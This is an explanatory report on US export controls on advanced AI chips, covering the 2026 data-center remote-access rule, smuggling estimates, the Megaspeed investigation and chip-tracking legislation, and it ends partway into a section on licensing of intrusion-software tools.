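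The rule would have capped each country in the middle of its three tiers, such as Singapore, Malaysia or Brazil, at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, would have been exempt.

Companies that wanted to build larger data centers could have applied to become validated end users. Those based in the United States or a close ally could seek "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world but place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Companies based in the middle tier could seek "national" status, which covered one country at a time and had separate limits.

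Cloud providers could also have been guilty of aiding and abetting a violation if a customer trained a controlled model on rented chips and then exported the model without a license. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025) recommended that providers ask whether a customer intended to export its model.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for some of the security requirements. Two days before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US allies had protested. BIS promised a replacement but did not fully explain what it would contain. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies were unsure about the parts that repeated older BIS guidance, which led to the confusion over subsidiaries.

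The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept a license exception for companies that help manufacture advanced chips. It also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for those chips, so BIS can still control processors made in Taiwan.

### Who needs a license under section 744.24

The new restriction on data centers, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the person doing so has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to or for a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the access can be "direct or indirect". The section covers the chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

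The knowledge test applies at the time of the transaction. Suppose a server maker is about to ship to a Malaysian data center that has just announced a Chinese tenant. The server maker is aware of a high probability that the tenant will use the chips, which counts as knowledge, so it needs a license. It also needs one if the data center rents to a Singaporean cloud company known to resell its capacity to customers in Shanghai. BIS expects suppliers and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect owners.

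A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba is covered because Alibaba's headquarters are in Hangzhou. A Singaporean company with some Chinese shareholders but no Chinese parent appears to fall outside the test, as does a startup that has genuinely moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. This gives Chinese founders a reason to relocate, and suppliers have to find out who runs a company as well as where it is registered.

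A data center operator can also need a license for chips it already has. Under the EAR, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. If an operator in Thailand bought chips to serve local banks and now wants to rent them to Tencent, it would be making a transfer, though the chips would not move. According to Morrison Foerster, the operator needs a license even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

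This let BIS regulate renting without giving up its older opinions. Wiley concludes that the rule significantly narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it. Renting out a data center whose chips are not on the control list still needs no license, regardless of its size or the customer, unless another control applies.

The approach also leaves out data centers in the United States. The license requirement does not apply when an American supplier sells chips to an American data center, because the sale involves no export, reexport or foreign transfer. As Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

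Foreign operators cannot avoid section 744.24 by building a US chip into a larger foreign-made system. A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled US parts is normally not subject to the EAR, but section 744.24 sets no minimum share.

BIS will review applications case by case, whereas a Chinese company that wants to own the same chips outside China faces a presumption of denial. Inside China, buyers licensed under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register (2026) can serve ordinary Chinese companies, as long as they keep out barred remote users. An online retailer in Shanghai could therefore use licensed H200s in China on easier terms than in Malaysia, if the Chinese government let in enough of the chips.

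### How many chips the threshold allows

BIS defines significant computing power as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The aggregate figure is the sum for all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3

A data center exceeds the threshold once it supplies 759 H100s to covered companies. The table also covers newer chips, using approximate TPP figures based on Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia's standard servers hold eight chips, so the last column shows how many full servers it takes to exceed the threshold.

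| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips under the threshold | Eight-chip servers needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 28 |

The threshold is fixed, so fewer chips fit under it as each generation becomes more powerful. If Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell processors were all B200s, their combined TPP would be about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold.

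The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies get, not to everything in the building. A data center with 20,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a license under this section. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) describes the threshold as low enough to cover almost any AI data center. She is right about the scale of the buildings, but not about what the threshold counts. Ninety-five H100 servers draw just under one megawatt at full power, and operators now build AI data centers of 100 megawatts and more.

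That is enough to train a large model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A company renting 758 H100s around the clock would need about five months to match that. The largest models of 2026 take far more computation, so a company under the limit could not train one in a useful amount of time.

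TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it, and one who rents 800 for a day exceeds it, even though the first gets more than 300 times as much computation.

The law firms' summaries also leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Wiley describes it as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese startups each rent 400 H100s from the same data center, each is well under the limit, but a cautious operator would count all 800 chips together, which puts them over it.

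### When several data centers count as one

An operator could try to avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips across several sites. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole.

An operator might provide the same Chinese customer with 250 H100s in each of four cities. Each site has a TPP of about 4 million, a third of the threshold. The operator needs a license only if the sites are linked, which brings the total to 15.8 million.

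Large cloud companies connect nearly all their sites. They copy customers' data between regions so that a power failure in one city doesn't destroy it, and they move work to wherever machines are free. Under a broad reading of the definition, a company's worldwide network could count as a single data center. Morrison Foerster identifies the aggregation method as a key issue for public comments and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

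A narrow reading would weaken the rule in a different way. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips working closely together, but a finished model can run on many small, largely separate clusters. A Chinese company could place copies of its model in a dozen unconnected sites, each below the threshold. BIS has a reason to count such sites together, because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. But sites that do not share work or data do not fit the definition as Morrison Foerster describes it.

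### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video a social media user sees next. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to Chinese companies with large businesses abroad, such as the social media company ByteDance and the online retailer Alibaba, because they use many chips to run recommendations.

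Operators may find the exemption hard to apply. They can identify a customer from contracts and company records, but they usually can't see what programs the customer runs. The same chips can train a recommendation system one day and a language model the next, and that change in end use could require a license. An operator that wants to rely on the exemption would therefore need some way to learn what its customers are running, such as a promise in the contract or technical monitoring.

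### Deadlines for existing services and shipments

BIS gave data centers already serving covered companies 90 days to get a license. After that, an operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat is effective even against a company with no American staff or offices, because data centers need to keep buying new chips. Operators must obtain the license within the 90 days, not just apply for it, so they also depend on how quickly BIS handles a type of application it has never reviewed before.

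Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect had a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. The table's dates for the two grace periods come from SemiAnalysis, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 21, 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments already under way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
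| February 17, 2027 | Existing services to covered companies need a license or must stop |

### The separate requirement for five countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This requirement applies whether or not a Chinese company will use the chips, and regardless of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. For example, a supplier needs a license to send a Malaysian university a few H100s for medical research.

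BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that someone may send the chips on to a barred buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored the license requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced with its worldwide system. They cover three groups of countries of concern, which include China and Qatar.

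A company is exempt from the five-country requirement if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. For the exemption to apply, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

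The exemption does not apply to section 744.24. Microsoft's Malaysian data center would need a license to supply 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, just as a local operator would.

### Disputes over the rule

Companies and outside experts objected first to how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it without the usual advance notice and public comment, citing its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies often reserve such interim final rules for emergencies. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

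The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Just before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The department had already been preparing the rule for some time, and its main argument does not depend on Megaspeed. BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of the existing one, because a Chinese company that needs a license to own a cluster of chips in Malaysia should not be able to get the same computing power by renting the cluster.

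#### Earlier deployments

Lawyers also disagree with BIS about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about this in the rule "significant but contestable." If a deployment was legal, its operator only has to get a license to continue. If it already needed a license, the companies involved, including suppliers, could face penalties for past conduct, and BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case.

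The 2009 and 2014 opinions favor the operators. According to Wiley, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a license. Companies signed long and expensive contracts on that understanding. However, the opinions covered the service and did not excuse an illegal shipment of chips. If a data center was secretly a subsidiary of a Chinese company, or if the tenant was the real buyer of the chips, the supplier would have needed a license all along. An ordinary rental from an independent operator is much harder to call a violation.

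#### The choice of countries

The five-country requirement puts local data center companies at a disadvantage to American ones, and Southeast Asia has more to lose than most regions. The large American cloud companies mostly finance their own construction, and Garcia Herrero estimates that in June 2026, 48 percent of operating capacity in the United States was in data centers that companies had built for their own use. Southeast Asia's data center boom relied heavily on Chinese tenants, who dominate the region's market for renting advanced chips. Lenders there now have to consider whether a project can find other customers.

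The government argues that the risk of diversion is higher in these countries, and some trade data supports this for Indonesia and Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues found that the servers in those countries' trade cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, which suggests that many contained AI chips. But they also believe that the United States is the largest source of chips that reach China through reexport. If so, a license requirement for five other countries does not cover the largest source, and the exemption for US-headquartered companies relies on those companies to keep track of their chips.

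BIS can also put pressure on governments. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List. These threats give countries such as Malaysia and Thailand a reason to police their own data centers, but could also encourage governments to look for suppliers outside the United States.

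#### Lost and delayed business

The first effects appeared before any of the deadlines. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. They add that Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

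Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, reported on November 25 that the cost of renting Nvidia's B300 was falling. The chief executive of Liquid Compute said that Asian data centers were trying to sell their capacity to American customers. One would expect prices to fall if Chinese companies had been renting many of these chips and suddenly could not.

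SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The figure is an early estimate from two weeks after the rule took effect. It combines canceled projects, which are lost business, with delayed ones that may go ahead once BIS grants a license or the operator finds a new tenant. Some of the delays could end quickly because they come from suppliers that stopped all shipments while they worked out what the rule required.

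The figure also doesn't show how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. Many had expected the restrictions. Reuters reported on November 12, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the rules changed (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve overseas capacity, and smaller laboratories were considering doing so in Southeast Asia. Companies that reserve chips early are still subject to the February deadline, but they get three more months of use. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and keep using data centers abroad to run finished models.

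### The Remote Access Security Act

The companies in the Reuters report were worried about a bill in Congress as well as the BIS rule. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the government control remote access to an item in the same way as its export. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. The bill had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation.

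The act would matter even with section 744.24 in force. BIS can currently regulate renting only when someone exports, reexports or transfers chips, which is why data centers in the United States are outside the rule. The act would give BIS authority over remote access itself, so it could require an American cloud company to get a license before renting chips in Virginia to a customer in Beijing. BIS would also have a firmer legal basis if an operator cited the 2009 opinion to argue in court that Congress had never given the agency power over computing services.

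BIS would still have to write rules on which customers, chips and amounts of computing power need a license, because the bill would not set a threshold or ban any particular rental. BIS could keep the 12,000,000 TPP limit or choose another. A future administration could loosen the rules without repealing the act, as the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

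## How well do the controls on chips and data centers hold?

Smugglers evade the controls on a large scale. By the end of 2025, they had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China, which made up about a third of the country's AI computing power. But China still had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its AI companies were short of chips in December 2026.

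### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from court cases, press investigations and trade statistics. The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI measures chips in "H100-equivalents", based on how fast they calculate. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, and it is 90 percent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

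Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

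The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find about 25 percent of diverted computing power, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. For every 100 chips detected, the total smuggled would be 125 at the highest rate and 1,000 at the lowest. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged smuggling, and no court has ruled on either.

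| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | As of November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Stated as a minimum |

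The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from a figure by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used the think tank's method for counting dealers. An error in that method would affect all three estimates.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote that SemiAnalysis's commercial database, which tracks the production and destination of every AI chip, shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The firm has long seen far more chips leave the supply chain than appear in data centers outside China. However, it can mistake a chip in a warehouse, or in a data center it has missed, for a smuggled one, and outsiders can't check the full database.

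The number of chips depends on the model. At the maximum power of Nvidia's standard servers, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or about 840,000 B200s, which together have the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* put the number of chips at up to 1.5 million. These figures are higher than Epoch AI's median, but they include most of 2026, so they and Epoch AI's estimate may both be right.

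Trade statistics support the view that smuggling is widespread. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found a similar gap in trade between Malaysia and China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. However, the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, and part of the 2026 trade with Taiwan may be licensed H200s.

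These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal before November 2026. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of its chips into China, which would have been illegal without a license. The company denies it, and nobody had announced US charges against it as of early December.

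The US government has confirmed the outline of its Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after finding signs of possible diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over and is leading a criminal investigation. Its public statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

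The main evidence of smuggling is a gap in Megaspeed's inventory. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found there.

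*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reports of other problems with Nvidia's account. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they held none of Megaspeed's equipment. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed also imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips into the country in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. These reports raise doubts about how well Nvidia could track its products, but they don't show that the chips went to China.

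Megaspeed says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Singapore is separately investigating the company for corporate fraud and misleading its suppliers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, left the company on November 12, 2026, and was back in the role by early December. His departure mattered for export policy because he was the industry's most prominent defender of selling chips to China, and Patel and colleagues expected restrictions to advance faster without him. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the November rule on data centers the first policy response to the Megaspeed case, though Commerce had already been preparing it.

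In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel called Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, to ask whether the agency was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported that Commerce investigators afterward had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and that the department had not said who gave the order. Members of Congress from both parties want to know what the government told Nvidia and when, and House Democrats asked Commerce for its records on the matter by December 1.

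That day, two House committees questioned Jensen Huang for 11 hours in private. In his prepared statement, he said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang then admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied (Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). As Meeks described it, the admission was about Nvidia chips in general, not Megaspeed's.

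Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. Gioino reports that Scott also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company, that BIS had sent since January 2025. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. If that is true, Nvidia's claim that it acted voluntarily is stronger, and Commerce has to explain why it did not formally stop sales to a buyer it suspected in 2024. Two days after the House interview, Scott told Huang at a public hearing to preserve all of Nvidia's related documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

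### Prosecutions and penalties

In the largest US chip smuggling case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and others in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to a front company. Prosecutors say most of the servers went on to China, but the indictment gives a figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived. Grunewald reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred in total.

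Some smaller cases have led to guilty pleas. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. According to their plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List.

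Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found that in each of four federal cases since 2025, shell companies bought the chips and false paperwork hid where they were going. The sellers often had reason to be suspicious, because little-known companies were ordering far more chips than their businesses could use.

Chip smuggling is profitable enough to attract new smugglers when prosecutors catch existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment would have brought in an extra $255 million before expenses, almost twice the penalty Cadence paid.

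### What limits enforcement

BIS has a small staff for its workload. In 2024, it had fewer than 600 employees to write rules, review licenses and investigate violations for every product under the EAR. It stationed about a dozen export control officers abroad to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. One officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australia.

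An inspection shows only where the chips are that day. They can leave a week later, and an inspector who sees a full rack of servers in one building can't tell whether the owner's other servers are in another building or another country. Megaspeed cites the inspections it has undergone as proof of innocence, but US officials remain suspicious. Inside China, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs the Chinese government's permission to inspect.

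The new license requirement for five countries will add to BIS's work. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish country-by-country evidence of diversion, or show how much more diversion the new licenses would prevent than better enforcement of the old rules. Without that evidence, it will be hard to tell later whether the requirement worked.

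American agents also have no police powers abroad, so they depend on governments whose laws may not forbid the trade. Reselling restricted chips within China is legal. Singapore has been more helpful. Its police joined the June 2025 inspection, and its prosecutors have charged the head of Aperia, a local Nvidia partner, who has pleaded not guilty. But these governments pursue their own interests. Singapore, for example, said it was not investigating Alice Huang over alleged ties to China.

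Indictments in Taiwan offer a rare count of both the servers that authorities stopped and those that got through. Prosecutors there have described a scheme that routed 64 servers with Nvidia B300 chips through Japan. Morales (2026) reports in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* that the authorities stopped 56 of them because of problems with their documents. Across all the indictments, 74 servers got through, so the authorities caught 56 of 130, or 43 percent. The rate for all smuggling is almost certainly lower, since the indictments cover only schemes that prosecutors found.

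After Nvidia stopped shipments to Southeast Asia in November 2026, some smugglers turned to Europe, according to *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). The new route may be slower and more expensive, but BIS now has to watch more countries with the same staff.

### Chip location verification and the Chip Security Act

Chips that report their location could reduce the number of inspectors needed. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, which replies with a signature that only it can produce. The server times the reply. Because data travels through fiber-optic cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

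For example, suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, just across the border from Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, could not reply in less than 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since the network may just be busy. A disconnected chip sends no reply at all, which gives the authorities a reason to investigate but no information about where the chip is.

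The method also can't identify who is using the chip. A server in Johor would pass the test even if its owner were illegally renting it to a Chinese company, so location checks would help much more with enforcing the controls on shipments than with enforcing the November rule on remote access.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can prepare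 for them, and that a year is too long to wait. The first objection is serious, because the act would add little to existing checks if Commerce chose scheduled audits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. However, Nvidia had announced optional software in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location, which supports Foster's account.

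The security objection is that any feature that lets outsiders communicate with a chip might also let hackers in. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would help hostile actors. Supporters of verification reply that a chip can answer a location request without letting anyone read its data or turn it off. This is true of the basic method, but the software that answers the request could still have flaws, and a later law could require more than location checks.

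Privacy mainly concerns foreign companies and governments, which may not want the United States to know where their data centers are. A system based on signal delays can limit what it reveals, since it only has to show that a chip is outside China, not where exactly it is. That may not satisfy buyers who distrust the American government. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, and a legal tracking requirement would give Huawei a selling point in other countries as well.

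The act was close to passing in early December. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the House's defense bill includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking machines, and that Congress was on track to approve the new controls within days.

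### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

The controls have clearly limited how much computing power China has. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a global total of about 22 million. Chips that China imported legally or made itself bring its total to about 1.9 million, or 9 percent. Rented chips would raise that share, but China has some of the world's largest internet companies, which would probably have bought far more chips without the controls.

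Chinese companies have not been able to make up the difference at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei also relied on foreign factories for longer than the controls were meant to allow. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that a stockpile of chips made by TSMC supported its production in 2024 and 2025. The restrictions on memory therefore seem to hold back Chinese production more than those on finished chips, which smugglers can bring in ready to use.

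Reports from China are mixed. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* notes that DeepSeek's chief executive has repeatedly said the company is short of computing power, but it also describes data centers standing idle in 2024, when renting Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States. A country can have both idle chips and a shortage if its chips are scattered among small or badly run sites while its best laboratories need large clusters. More recent evidence points to a real shortage. Morales reported in December 2026 that a lack of chips was threatening to slow AI development in China. Buyers have also paid smugglers up to twice the normal price, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily get what they needed elsewhere.

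The effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to measure. In a November 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, a group of senators cited estimates that China's best models were six to nine months behind America's. That is a small gap for a country with less than a tenth of the world's computing power. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the American models themselves, so they don't have to repeat every expensive experiment. Smuggled and rented chips have also helped. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes the documents.

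A shortage of chips may affect the use of AI more than the quality of the best model. A laboratory can stay fairly close to the frontier by reserving its chips for one large training run, but that leaves fewer to serve customers, run AI agents and test new ideas. These uses take a growing share of computing power, so comparing only the best models probably understates the controls' effect on China.

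## Which cybersecurity tools need an export license?

Most cybersecurity tools don't need a US export license. The requirement applies mainly to products that create, deliver or remotely control intrusion software, which gets past a device's defenses to extract data or alter how the device runs. But a license exception covers most sales of these products to private companies and many sales to governments.

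The rules allow this much leeway because attackers and defenders use the same tools. A company can hire penetration testers to check its security by trying to break into its network. Their programs exploit flaws, hide from antivirus software and take control of machines, just as a criminal's would. Testing a program can't show whether its user has the network owner's permission.

Defenders also need to share what they know across borders, often within hours. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's firewall. To fix it, the company needs a description of the flaw and often an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. If the researcher had to wait weeks for a license, attackers who found the same flaw could use it in the meantime.

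### From the 2013 agreement to the 2022 rule

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to their common control list in 2013, after reports that Western companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. To meet their definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program carry out external instructions.

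The members controlled the systems that generate, operate and deliver intrusion software, the know-how behind those systems, and the know-how for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself.

BIS proposed a US version in May 2015 that would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. BIS received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said the entries covered more than the government intended, and that companies would need licenses for ordinary security work. Researchers objected most to the control on know-how. Explaining how an exploit works can teach someone to write one, so the researcher in Texas might have needed a license to email the German company, or even to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office.

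The United States did not amend its proposal. It went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed to three main changes in December 2017:

- **Command and control.** This phrase replaced broader wording about operating intrusion software or communicating with it. The old wording could have covered a defensive product that communicates with malware in order to study it.
- **Disclosure and response.** The control on know-how no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, so that they can fix it. It also no longer applies to "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.
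- **Updates.** The software entry excludes programs that only deliver basic updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

BIS issued the revised controls as an interim rule in October 2021. It received only 12 comments this time, delayed the effective date by 45 days to March 7, 2022, and clarified the text that May, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022).

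### What the control list covers

The US entries follow the Wassenaar text. They require a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applies.

| ECCN | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed or modified to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software |
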